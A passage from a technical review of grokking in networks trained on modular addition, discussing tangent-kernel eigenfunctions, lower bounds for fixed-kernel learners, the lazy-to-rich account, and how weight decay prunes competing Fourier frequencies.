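She repeated the test on three more random draws of passages. The kernel did better than principal components on all 14 features in the first draw, 11 of 14 in the second, and 11 of 13 in the third, where one feature had too few examples. Its average lead was about 0.03 in each draw, but for infinitives in the first draw it scored 0.98 against 0.89. Principal components did better on punctuation in two of the three draws.

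These results do support using gradients. In a deep model, unlike the one-layer transformer, a change in activations can grow or disappear over many layers before it reaches the output, and the kernel accounts for this. The model also needs the grammar of the next word for its predictions, so a method that favors directions with a strong effect on the output should do well on that feature. It might do less well on features of the earlier text that matter little for the next word.

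The test is easier than the one on modular addition in that it uses the grammatical labels to choose the best direction for each feature. The result therefore shows that the candidates include useful directions, but not that a researcher could pick them out without labels. Nobody has a complete circuit for grammar in Gemma to compare the directions with.

### Matching a feature and using it

Lin acknowledges that her results are correlational, because she did not delete the matching directions from any network. Nanda and colleagues did delete frequencies, but they used the weights to choose them. In the four networks they trained from additional seeds, removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, compared with 4.7 for guessing all 113 answers with equal probability. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss in all four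 networks.

Those experiments make it likely that the frequencies in Lin's transformer matter too. But they do not show that the kernel's ranking identifies what matters, because the kernel was not used to choose the deletions.

A direct test would be simple for the unembedding, because each eigenvector of K_U corresponds to one direction in the 64-dimensional space of r₂. An experimenter could delete the directions of one block and measure the accuracy. The same test would work for W_out, using directions in the hidden activations. For W_in and the attention matrices, an eigenvector corresponds to a pattern of weight changes instead of a single activation direction, so it is less obvious what to delete.

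The unembedding would be a useful place to start, because its two blocks should behave differently when deleted. The first contains the sum modes, and the second contains waves in a and b, with a score of 3.92 out of 4. The vector r₁, which carries waves in a and b, goes directly into r₂ as well as into the neurons. When Nanda and colleagues replaced this direct contribution with its average, their network's accuracy did not change. Its logits depended on the hidden activations mainly through the sum modes. If Lin's smaller network works the same way, deleting the first block should ruin its answers and deleting the second should do little harm, even though both blocks match Fourier features almost perfectly.

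## Networks that keep their initial kernel

If training left the tangent kernel unchanged, a network would do regression with the kernel it had before it saw any labels. In modular addition, such a network can memorize its training pairs but learns almost nothing about the remaining pairs, even though the leading eigenfunctions of its kernel span complete Fourier families.

### Why the leading modes carry no information

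For a given answer c, the correct output is 1 at the p pairs with a + b = c and 0 at all others. Its mean is 1/p, and subtracting the mean leaves the target

t(a, b) = δ(a + b, c) − 1/p,

where the addition is modulo p. The inner product of t with any function g(a) of the first number is

Σ_a g(a) Σ_b [δ(a + b, c) − 1/p] = Σ_a g(a) (1 − p · 1/p) = 0,

because for each a exactly one b gives the answer c. The same calculation works for functions of b. The 2(p − 1) modes that dominate the initial kernel are all functions of a alone or of b alone, so they contribute nothing to t. The whole target lies among the (p − 1)² functions with the lowest eigenvalue.

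Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show that when the starting weights are small, the parts of the gradient that link a single number to the answer cancel, and only the parts that involve both numbers drive the learning.

At p = 29, the target's eigenvalue in the average initial kernel of W₁ is 2, compared with 31 for functions of a alone, so the network learns it slowly. If the task were to repeat a, the target would depend on a alone, and the network would learn it quickly, from a few examples of each number.

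The main obstacle for a fixed-kernel network is that it can fit the target only by memorizing each pair separately. The eigenvalue 2 comes entirely from the term 2δ(a, a′)δ(b, b′), which links each pair only to itself. Learning is also slow, but the network could make up for that by training for longer.

### What the kernel predicts for a held-out pair

The average initial kernel's value for two pairs depends only on whether they have the same a, the same b, both or neither. A held-out pair never coincides with a training pair, so the term that requires both numbers to match does not affect its prediction. For a network whose output starts at zero, regression with this kernel gives a held-out pair the output

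f_c(a, b) = m_c + u_c(a) + v_c(b),

which is a constant plus a function of a plus a function of b. These are exactly the functions that are orthogonal to the target.

The predictions are worse than guesses. Suppose that p = 29 and the pair (3, 4) is held out. No other pair with a = 3 or b = 4 has the answer 7. Under the average kernel of W₁, a training example affects the output at (3, 4) in the first training step only if it has a = 3 or b = 4, so no example raises the output for 7 there. Every other answer occurs once among the pairs with a = 3 and once among the pairs with b = 4. If 70 percent of the table is used for training, an average of 1.4 of these two pairs are in the training set and raise that answer's output.

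Training to convergence roughly preserves this order, so the correct answer ends up with one of the lowest scores. Held-out accuracy should then be close to zero, compared with 3.4 percent for random guessing.

Actual networks show the same pattern while they are memorizing. Lin's quadratic network had zero held-out accuracy when it had already fitted its training pairs. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80 percent of the table, with random labels on a tenth of those pairs. Without weight decay, their network fitted all the training labels and got none of the remaining pairs right. These networks could change their kernels, so low held-out accuracy alone does not prove that they were still in the kernel regime.

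Gromov stated in 2023 that infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime do not grok tasks with modular functions. He reported no experiment testing this, but the calculation above supports his statement for addition.

### A lower bound from relabeling

The calculation relies on a perfectly symmetric kernel, but a finite network's kernel is symmetric only on average. Mohamadi and colleagues proved a more general result, which requires only that relabeling the inputs and answers not change the probability distribution of the kernel. Networks with independent random starting weights meet this condition.

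Their argument starts from the symmetry of training described earlier, which means that a network learns a scrambled addition table exactly as well, on average, as the ordinary one. They show that this symmetry also holds for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. The expected error on ordinary addition therefore equals the average error over all relabeled tables.

After training on n pairs x₁, …, x_n, a predictor with a fixed kernel K computes each output as a weighted sum of the n functions K(·, x₁), …, K(·, x_n). The labels determine the weights but not the functions, so weighted sums of the same n functions must fit every relabeled table equally well.

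A fixed set of functions cannot fit all the relabeled addition tables well, because there are too many of them. Over all relabelings, the correct output for one answer takes every pattern that has a single 1 in each row and each column of the grid. Once the mean is subtracted, these patterns are spread evenly over (p − 1)² dimensions, so n functions can capture, on average, at most a share n/(p − 1)² of the target. With p = 29 and 100 training pairs, that is 100/784, or about 13 percent. Memorizing 100 of the 841 pairs and predicting zero elsewhere would capture about 12 percent.

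Mohamadi and colleagues handle all p outputs together. They compare the predictor with one that outputs zero everywhere, and prove that its expected squared error over the whole table is at least a share

1 − 1/p − (n/p²) exp(2/(p − 1))

of the zero predictor's error. In their main theorem they state the result less precisely. There is some constant C such that, with fewer than Cp² training pairs, the error is at least half that of the zero predictor. Although they do not give a value for C, the formula implies that the error stays above half until training covers about 43 percent of the table at p = 29, or 48 percent at p = 113. The threshold approaches 50 percent as p grows.

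The error in the theorem is an average over all pairs, including those used in training, so the theorem does not necessarily imply that a fixed kernel begins to generalize once it has seen about half of the table. If the network fits its training pairs exactly, all the error comes from the held-out pairs, and dividing the bound by their share of the table gives a bound on their average error.

| Share of table in training | p = 29, all pairs | p = 29, held-out pairs | p = 113, all pairs | p = 113, held-out pairs |
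|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 64% | 92% | 69% | 98% |
| 50% | 43% | 86% | 48% | 96% |
| 70% | 21% | 71% | 28% | 93% |

The entries are the smallest possible squared errors, as percentages of the zero predictor's error. As the training share rises, the error over all pairs falls mainly because there are fewer held-out pairs. For any fixed training share below 100 percent, the bound for held-out pairs approaches 100 percent as p grows. A network that keeps its initial kernel never has enough data to learn the rule.

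### Fitting the training pairs is easy

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data, so the initial kernel can explain grokking only if it can fit that data. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore also examined whether it can. They used a regression version of the task, in which each example is one of p³ triples (a, b, c) and the network outputs a single number. The correct output is p if a + b = c and 0 otherwise.

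They proved that regression with the initial kernel fits any consistent set of training labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of hidden units is greater than

36 ρ log(n/δ),

where ρ is the number of training triples that contain the most common value of c. For randomly chosen triples, ρ is typically about n/p, so for n of order p² the required width is of order p, up to logarithms. Below n/(3p) hidden units, the network has fewer weights than training examples, and some sets of labels are impossible to fit.

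The two limits are far apart. For p = 29, with 841 training triples, 40 of which contain the most common c, the guarantee requires about 16,300 hidden units for 99 percent confidence, while the impossibility result applies only below 10. The true requirement is much closer to the lower figure, because 40 units are enough for an exact fit when the random weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. The square of a hidden value q_a + r_b contains the product 2q_a r_b, which is different for every pair (a, b), so each extra unit adds an independent direction until there are as many units as examples of a given c.

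For the ordinary version with p outputs, Lin's network had to fit about 589 pairs with 29 output values each, or 17,081 numbers. It had 44,544 weights, so the number of weights does not prevent it from memorizing the training pairs with the initial kernel. One would therefore expect an early phase, while the kernel stays close to its initial form, in which the network gets every training pair right but fails on held-out pairs.

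### Why changing the kernel reduces the data needed

The same relabeling symmetry applies to a network that learns features, so it must also do equally well, on average, on every scrambled table. But it can adapt its kernel to the table it is trained on. The functions it combines at the end then depend on the labels, so the counting argument no longer applies. Mohamadi and colleagues note that any learning algorithm can be written as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the labels.

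Kumar and Sankaranarayanan isolated the effect of the features in networks with 512 hidden units trained at p = 31. At various points in training, they froze a copy of the hidden layer and fitted new output weights to it by regression on the training pairs alone, which amounts to kernel regression with the hidden layer's current kernel. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the share of hidden activity in the sum modes rose from about 2 to 12 percent. In every run, the refitted output reached 90 percent held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. The regression used the same training pairs each time, so the refitted output improved because the features changed.

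Mohamadi and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the data that feature learning requires. In the regression version, consider a network with at least 8p hidden units that fits its n training triples exactly, and whose largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With high probability, its squared error over all triples is at most of order

(p²/n) log³ n

times the zero predictor's error. The error becomes small once n is well above p², apart from logarithms. Since there are p³ triples, this is a fraction of about 1/p, whereas a fixed kernel needs a constant fraction.

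They measured complexity by the largest weight because earlier work had shown that full-batch AdamW, if it converges, ends at a candidate solution to the problem of minimizing the loss under a limit on the largest weight.

### A network that meets the conditions

The upper bound would be empty if no network could fit the task with small weights. The exact Fourier solution of Mohamadi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, rules this out, because its weights never exceed 1, whatever the value of p. For each frequency it uses eight hidden units. Write A = ωa and B = ωb. The first four units give

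(cos A + cos B)² − (cos A − cos B)² = 4 cos A cos B,

(sin A + sin B)² − (sin A − sin B)² = 4 sin A sin B,

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves 4 cos(A + B). The other four combine a sine of one number with a cosine of the other and give 4 sin(A + B) in the same way. The output weights multiply these by cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) and add the results, which gives 4 cos(ω(a + b − c)). For odd p, summing over all p frequencies, including zero, gives 4p at the correct answer and exactly 0 at every other.

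Unlike in Gromov's solution, the units come in pairs with opposite signs, so the difference modes and the waves that depend on only one of the input numbers cancel exactly. A wider network can use several copies of each unit with smaller weights, which lowers the largest weight further.

This construction shows that suitable networks exist. Mohamadi and colleagues rely on experiments for evidence that gradient descent finds them. They trained networks by plain gradient descent with a small penalty on the largest weight, using 2p^2.25 triples. At p = 47, this is 11 percent of all triples. Their lower bound implies that a fixed kernel trained on less than about 46 percent has more than half the error of the zero predictor. The networks generalized, and their largest weight did not grow with p. Without the penalty, a few weights grew with p, but the researchers consider this unimportant to the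 overall behavior.

### Squared error and classification error

For the ordinary task with p outputs, Mohamadi and colleagues prove a weaker upper bound of about p^(5/3) training pairs, up to logarithms. The bound holds if the network has on the order of p hidden units and separates the correct answer from the others by a large margin relative to its largest weight. That many pairs is about 1/p^(1/3) of the table, a fraction that shrinks slowly as p grows. At p = 29 it is about a third before any constant factor, so the bound is of little use for networks as small as Lin's.

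This upper bound also concerns the share of wrong answers, while the lower bound for fixed kernels concerns squared error. The two are directly comparable only in the regression version, where both use squared error. A large squared error does not always mean wrong answers. A network that outputs 0.1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others is always right, yet its squared error is 81 percent of the zero predictor's. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether every fixed kernel with the relabeling symmetry must also give many wrong answers, though they suspect that a result of this kind is possible. For the perfectly symmetric average kernel, the calculation for held-out pairs clearly suggests that accuracy is poor too.

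Lin's quadratic network was trained on 70 percent of the table, which is above the 43 percent at which the bound falls to half the zero predictor's error, so the simple form of the theorem does not apply to it. The explicit formula still applies. It implies that a network of this size that kept its initial kernel and fitted its training pairs would have at least 71 percent of the zero predictor's squared error on the held-out pairs.

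### Later bounds

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, reduced the amount of data needed by using hidden units that apply a sine to their input. Two such units can represent modular addition exactly. They proved that a network with a small, fixed number of these units generalizes from about p training examples, up to logarithmic factors, if it fits them all. In their experiments, one-layer transformers also needed less data with sine units than with standard ones.

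They also proved that about p examples is close to the minimum for any learner that treats all the answers alike, including standard networks trained by gradient descent. Intuitively, such a learner cannot distinguish between two answers that never appeared in training. This second bound concerns wrong answers, but it does not settle the question that Mohamadi and colleagues left open, because it applies to every such learner, with or without a fixed kernel, and is far below a constant fraction of the table.

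For some targets, the ability to learn features does not help. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) applied a similar symmetry argument to the Möbius function, which is 1 for products of an even number of distinct primes, −1 for products of an odd number, and 0 for numbers with a repeated prime factor. The inputs are a number's digits in a prime base, or its remainders after division by many primes. For kernels with the matching symmetry, the number of examples needed to do even slightly better than predicting zero grows faster than any power of the number of digits or remainders. Pozdnyakov proved a similar limit for fully connected networks trained by a noisy form of gradient descent, whose kernels can change during training.

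## How far the kernel moves before the network generalizes

A network that kept its initial kernel would not learn modular addition, so the kernel has to change before held-out accuracy can rise. Researchers disagree about when the kernel changes. Some argue that it hardly changes while the network memorizes, and that the long plateau in grokking lasts until it does. Others have found that the kernel or the hidden features change well before the network generalizes. The two sides have mostly used different measures, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

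### Grokking as a late exit from the kernel regime

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network groks when it first fits its training data in the lazy regime and learns features only later. This requires a network that starts lazy and labels that align poorly with the top eigenvectors of its initial kernel. It also requires enough data for the network to generalize eventually, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

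They worked out the details for a small regression problem. The inputs are random vectors x with D entries, and the target is ½(β · x)² for a fixed vector β. Each hidden unit computes h = w · x and passes on h + ½εh², and the network averages the units and multiplies the result by α. Up to a constant factor, its tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε(x · x′) w̄ · (x + x′) + ε²(x · x′) xᵀMx′,

where w̄ is the average of the units' weight vectors and M is the average of wwᵀ. In a wide untrained network, w̄ is zero and M is the identity. Linear functions of x then have the eigenvalue 1/D, while most quadratic functions have only 2ε²/D². The target is quadratic, but the network begins by fitting the training data with a linear function, which raises the test loss. Later the weights turn toward β and the test loss falls.

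Kumar and colleagues followed this turn with the kernel-label alignment,

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

where y is the list of labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. In their model the numerator is proportional to |β|² Tr M + 8βᵀMβ. If β has length 1 and Tr M stays at D, turning M from the identity to the single direction β raises this from D + 8 to 9D, almost ninefold for large D. The alignment rose throughout training. Raising α, which makes the network lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it.

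In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as the labels. The network generalized immediately with the top eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized from that amount of data with the 100th. The target in modular addition resembles the later eigenvectors, since it lies entirely in the group with the lowest eigenvalue. Near the kernel regime, the squared distance the weights must travel to fit y is about yᵀK⁻¹y, and a longer distance makes it harder for the network to stay in the lazy regime. Under the average initial kernel of W₁ at p = 29, fitting the addition target takes 15.5 times as much squared movement as fitting an equally large function of a alone.

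A two-layer network trained on 90 percent of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, grokked while its weights grew. A gradual shrinking of the weights therefore cannot be the general explanation for grokking.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) gave a proof for a different setting in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They considered smooth networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. The starting weights are a fixed vector times a large number α, the initial output is zero, and the weight decay λ is small. Until shortly before the time (1/λ) log α, the network fits its training data as a classifier with the initial kernel would. Shortly after that time, it moves toward a solution that separates the classes by a large margin relative to the size of its weights.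 The transition becomes sharper on this time scale as α grows.

Lyu and colleagues constructed a task in which the early kernel solution generalizes and the later one overfits, so test accuracy collapses at the transition. For modular addition they relied on experiments, because their theorem does not cover the ReLU units they used there. A network trained on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 97 fitted its training pairs within a million steps but needed about ten times as long to generalize. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed generalization further.

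Mohamadi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on modular addition because they measured the kernel itself. They computed ‖K_t − K₀‖, the distance between the kernel at step t and the initial kernel, for one output on the training pairs. In two-layer networks, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. They report that simple transformers also leave the kernel regime only after overfitting.

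### Absolute and normalized distance

In image classifiers, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found the opposite. The kernel had moved significantly from its initial state before test performance began to rise. But they used a different distance,

1 − ⟨K_t, K₀⟩ / (‖K_t‖ ‖K₀‖),

where ⟨K_t, K₀⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. This normalized distance ignores the overall size of the kernel, whereas the absolute distance of Mohamadi and colleagues does not.

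Suppose, for example, that a kernel has only two eigenvectors, which stay fixed while the eigenvalues change, and that the labels lie along the second eigenvector.

| Kernel | Eigenvalues | Absolute distance | Normalized distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Second eigenvalue tripled | 4 and 3 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| The same, then everything 100 times larger | 400 and 300 | 496 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
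| Starting kernel, 100 times smaller | 0.04 and 0.01 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Both larger, the first more so | 12 and 2 | 8.1 | 0.003 | 0.16 |

In a hypothetical run that passes through the first three rows in order, the relative strength of the two patterns changes only in the first step, so the normalized distance changes only then. The absolute distance after that step is 0.4 percent of its final value and would look like zero on a graph of the whole run. A researcher using the normalized distance would therefore report an early change, while one using the absolute distance would report a late one. The hundredfold growth is plausible because the kernel of the quadratic network scales with the fourth power of the weights, so the weights need to grow only by a factor of 3.2.

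The fourth row corresponds to the kernel phase in the proof by Lyu and colleagues. During that phase, weight decay shrinks the weights while their direction hardly changes. If L = 2 and α = 100, then halfway to the transition the weights are ten times smaller and the kernel is a hundred times smaller. The absolute distance from the initial kernel is then 99 percent of that kernel's norm, although the eigenfunctions are still close to the initial ones.

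Comparing the absolute distance with ‖K₀‖ would help show whether the kernel changes shape early. If the kernel has moved by less than 10 percent of its initial norm, the normalized distance cannot exceed about 0.005. An early change of shape can therefore be ruled out if the early movement is negligible relative to ‖K₀‖, but not if it is negligible only relative to the later movement.

The normalized distance also has a weakness, because the largest eigenvalues dominate it. The average kernels of the quadratic network at p = 29 show the effect. With Gaussian starting weights of equal variance in both layers, the untrained kernel has eigenvalues in the proportion 3,724 for the constant function, 186 for functions of a or b alone, and 12 for everything else. With Gromov's weights, the proportion is 12,586 for the constant function, 473 for functions of a or b alone, 239 for the sum and difference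 modes, and 29 for the rest. The normalized distance between the two kernels is only 0.01, or 0.08 without the constant function. A network could therefore acquire the entire Fourier circuit while this measure stayed close to zero.

### What changes on the plateau

The two findings also refer to different moments. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the large change comes after the network has fitted its training data, while Zheng and colleagues found that a significant change comes before test performance rises. The grokking plateau lies between these moments, so a kernel that changed during the plateau would fit both findings. Nanda and colleagues' transformer changed during this period, relying more and more on its key frequencies while its test performance was still poor. The lazy-to-rich account also allows for this, unless one takes it to mean that features start to change only when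 test performance does.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested that strict reading on modular addition, composition of permutations, and sparse parity, where the answer depends on three hidden positions in a list of 40 signs. They measured the critical dimension of the final hidden layer instead of the kernel's distance from its starting point. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the hidden activity still has at least an even chance of letting a linear boundary separate inputs with different answers. A lower value means the network has organized its inputs better by answer.

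In every combination of task and architecture, roughly 20 to 80 percent of the total decrease on training data, and 5 to 50 percent on held-out data, came before held-out accuracy started to rise. This contradicts the strict reading. However, these shares cover both the plateau and the time before the network had fitted its training data, so they do not show how much of the decrease happened during memorization itself. The lower shares on held-out data also suggest that part of the early progress was specific to the training examples.

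Kumar and colleagues compared Nanda and colleagues' transformer with its linearized version, which keeps the initial kernel. The two training curves separated early, yet the transformer still grokked. Kumar and colleagues attribute the early separation to weight decay and conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is "sufficient but not necessary" for delayed feature learning. A long lazy phase can therefore cause grokking, but grokking doesn't prove that a network went through a long lazy phase.

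Early movement of the kernel does not prove that the network is learning useful features. Chou and colleagues re-examined a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits, which uses only 1,000 training images and starting weights several times the usual size. Before test accuracy rose, the features got worse: the critical dimension increased, and the accuracy of a new linear classifier fitted to the hidden layer fell. No measure of distance from the initial kernel would distinguish such a change from an improvement. This may be relevant to the results of Zheng and colleagues, which also come from images, although they found that their measures of the features improved rapidly when the network generalized.

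### One number for many eigenfunctions

Kernel-label alignment at least compares the kernel with the task. Written in terms of the eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues λ_i, its numerator is

yᵀKy = Σ_i λ_i (u_i · y)².

For the average kernels at p = 29, with the constant function removed and a single answer as the label, the alignment rises from 0.008 before training to 0.06 with Gromov's weights. This sevenfold increase is much easier to detect than a normalized distance of 0.08. But the alignment's numerator, yᵀKy, does not show which eigenvalues grew. The target for one answer contains all 14 frequencies equally, so yᵀKy depends only on the average eigenvalue of the 28 sum modes. A network that gives each of these modes an eigenvalue of 239 has the same numerator as one that gives half of them 478 and the others zero. The denominators differ, but any other change to the kernel also affects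 them.

Because of the denominator, the alignment can also fall while the network is learning. In the last row of the table for two eigenvectors, the eigenvalue along the labels has doubled, but the other has tripled, and the alignment has dropped from 0.24 to 0.16. Chou and colleagues saw alignment rise steadily in some runs and move up and down in others, whereas Kumar and colleagues had reported a steady rise. A temporary drop does not necessarily mean the network lost any features.

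Kumar and colleagues applied the measure to the full tangent kernel, while Chou and colleagues applied it only to the last layer's kernel, which they compared with all the answers at once. Chou and colleagues also showed that, in an idealized case, the alignment is the rate at which the loss first falls, apart from the kernel's overall size. In that case, the hidden layer is frozen, and a new output layer starts at zero and is trained with squared error.

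Alignment also depends on which examples are used to measure it. A kernel can group training pairs with the same answer without doing so for held-out pairs, which would raise alignment on the training set through memorization alone. Chou and colleagues therefore tracked the difference between training and held-out alignment. This gap was typically largest after the network had fitted its training data and before held-out accuracy rose, and it shrank as the network generalized. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, but those runs also used different learning rates and in some cases more training data, so one cannot attribute the smaller gap to a single cause.

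Finding out which eigenfunctions turned toward the sum modes would require computing vᵀKv separately for the sine and cosine of each frequency. In a transformer with a few key frequencies, this would show whether those frequencies grow together or one after another. Unlike the alignment, this calculation requires knowing about the sum modes in advance.

### Is output scale a clean control?

Much of the support for the lazy-to-rich account comes from varying the output scale α. Kumar and colleagues set the learning rate to η₀/α² when they change α. With squared error and plain gradient descent, this keeps the initial speed of the outputs the same, so changing α mainly changes how lazy the training is.

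*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) argues that the rule of dividing the learning rate by α² fails for transformers trained with cross-entropy and AdamW. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a factor of α in the gradient largely cancels. The rule therefore changes the actual step size. It also changes the weight decay, because common implementations multiply weight decay by the learning rate. At α = 0.15, where grokking vanished in Kumar and colleagues' transformer, the rule makes both 44 times larger, and either change alone speeds up generalization.

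When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed and networks with larger α generalized sooner. They attribute this to the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. Multiplying the logits by α makes these probabilities more extreme, which affects training even if the network is no lazier.

The same objection may apply to an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues varied both laziness and weight decay. Their transformer grokked with α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. If the learning rate followed the η₀/α² rule there too, the relative decay per step in the three runs was 4, 20 and 2.6. The delay disappeared only in the run with the strongest decay per step, so decay strength could explain all three results.

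The criticism does not affect the regression problem or the modular-addition network that Kumar and colleagues trained by plain gradient descent. Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to transformers learning modular addition with adaptive optimizers. In those transformers, the effective number of dimensions in the final hidden vectors changed throughout training, which they take as a sign that the network was learning features the whole time. Researchers also use the labels differently. Chou and colleagues scaled the starting weights of the last layer and call the larger scale, which produced grokking, the rich setting, which is the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' usage.

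### Delayed and steady learners

Mohamadi and colleagues eliminated the gap between training and test accuracy by making the starting weights smaller. In their regression version of the task, at p = 47, both accuracies then improved more slowly. Researchers can use such runs to study whether a network that groks ends up with different features from one that never had a plateau.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, made this comparison at p = 113. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 70 percent of the table and varied only a factor multiplying the starting weights. They counted a run as grokking if the network took longer to generalize after fitting the training data than it had taken to fit that data. Grokking began at a factor of about 0.4, and networks with smaller starting weights learned steadily.

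Both kinds of network learned Fourier modes, though not necessarily at the same frequencies. The average inverse participation ratio, Gromov's measure of how strongly a hidden unit concentrates on a few frequencies, was 0.43 for the delayed learners and 0.53 for the steady ones. A unit that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally has a ratio of 0.5. The networks differed in how many weights they needed. With small starting weights, Manning-Coe and colleagues could delete far more weights before accuracy suffered, but this advantage disappeared with larger training batches.

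Singh and colleagues got a similar result when they changed the delay in another way, by placing LayerNorm at different points in a transformer. All the variants developed periodic embeddings, and those that generalized sooner also developed them sooner.

A kernel-based signal such as Lin's second cliff should therefore track feature learning. In her run, the cliff appeared as the network generalized after a delay, but a network that learns the same features without the delay should develop one too. Repeating her measurements with smaller starting weights would test this prediction. If it holds, a cliff at the end of training would not show whether the network had grokked. Detecting the delay would require comparing when the cliff forms with when the network fits its training data.

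A plateau does not always contain hidden progress that a kernel could reveal. Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained networks to classify patterns from the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that is either ordered or disordered. During the modular-addition plateau, the hidden units concentrated increasingly on single frequencies, but during the Ising plateau, the networks' representation of the grid's energy, the relevant feature, did not improve at all. The weights moved almost straight toward zero, as they would under weight decay alone. In such a run, the absolute distance from the initial kernel could grow steadily while the network learned no new features.

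## Which frequencies survive, and whether the initial kernel can tell

After training, the leading eigenfunctions of a transformer's kernel are waves at the few frequencies the network uses. Identifying those frequencies from the kernel before the circuit exists would be more useful. On average, an untrained kernel treats all frequencies alike, so a prediction would have to rely on chance differences, either in one network's starting weights or in which pairs were in its training set.

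### Competition inside one hidden unit

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how a hidden unit ends up with a single frequency. Their network resembles Gromov's, except that each unit uses the same input weights for a and b. These weights start out random, and like any list of p numbers, they are the sum of a constant and waves at all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. For a given frequency, let α and φ be the magnitude and phase of its wave in the input weights, and β and ψ the magnitude and phase in the output weights. Gromov's phase condition for addition becomes ψ = 2φ, so the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the phases are from meeting it.

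The analysis covers units that square their input, trained on the full table from very small weights. The outputs are then close to zero and all answers get nearly equal probability, so the units do not influence one another's gradients. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, so the frequencies within a unit don't influence one another either. Each follows its own equations:

dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

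dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.)

The two magnitudes speed up each other's growth, and they grow fastest when D is near zero. If D is above 90 degrees, cos D is negative and both shrink. Meanwhile, the third equation pulls D toward zero, so even a badly misaligned frequency starts to grow, but late.

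Take two frequencies in the same unit, both starting with α = β = 0.01. Frequency A is perfectly aligned and frequency B is off by 60 degrees. Solving the equations gives these values of β, with time measured in units of 1/p:

| Time | β for A | β for B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 0.22 | 0.067 | 3.2 |
| 61.8 | 1.0 | 0.088 | 11 |

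For most of this time the two frequencies are hard to tell apart. Growth speeds up as the magnitudes increase, so a small lead becomes decisive at the end. By then the weights are too large for the equations to be accurate, but A already dominates the unit. He et al. compare a frequency's starting magnitude and misalignment to a lottery ticket. They prove that if all frequencies start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate.

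With ordinary random weights, the magnitudes are not equal, and their differences probably matter more than misalignment. In the equations, B starts growing rapidly only 8 percent later than A, and the two would have done so at the same time if both of B's initial magnitudes had been 8 percent larger. A misalignment of 30 degrees delays rapid growth by 2 percent, 90 degrees by 21 percent and 120 degrees by 45 percent. In a unit with Gaussian starting weights, the magnitudes at different frequencies typically differ from their average by about 50 percent.

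### Pruning by weight decay

With weight decay, even such a narrow lead can mean that the leading frequency grows rapidly and the others never do. Wang and colleagues show this for a similar network by adding a term, −λ times the weight, to each equation. The solutions are the same as before, except that they are multiplied by a shrinking factor and time t is replaced by (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. This rescaled time never passes 1/λ, so a frequency that would have started to grow rapidly only after time 1/λ without weight decay never does so with it.

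In the example, A takes off at about 62.3/p and B at about 67.5/p. With λ = 0.0155p, the clock stops at 64.5/p, so B decays to zero. A still grows, but takes about three and a half times as long as it would with λ = 0.

This threshold acts at the beginning of training. He and colleagues also describe a later pruning, in a network that groks. They trained 512 ReLU units on 75 percent of the table modulo 23 with strong weight decay, and divide the run into three stages:

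1. Until about step 2,200 the network memorizes. Within each unit all frequencies grow at different speeds, so a leading frequency emerges with plenty of noise at the others. The network already answers (a, b) correctly if it has trained on (b, a), because its architecture treats the two alike, but it fails on every pair whose mirror image is also held out.
2. Until about step 10,000 the leading frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The total size of the weights still increases, and test loss drops sharply.
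3. After that the training loss is so small that weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and test accuracy creeps up to 100 percent.

Weight decay can remove whole units as well. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on addition modulo 31. They used the sizes of the outgoing weights to calculate how many units in the first layer were effectively in use. Nearly all were in use when the network had just fitted its training pairs, but only 59 to 67 percent were by the time test accuracy reached 95 percent. A unit stayed in use if its gradient was large compared with the weight decay. When they rescaled the gradients to be equally large for all units, 254 of the 256 remained effectively in use, and the network still used waves to add.

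### Why some networks keep only a few frequencies

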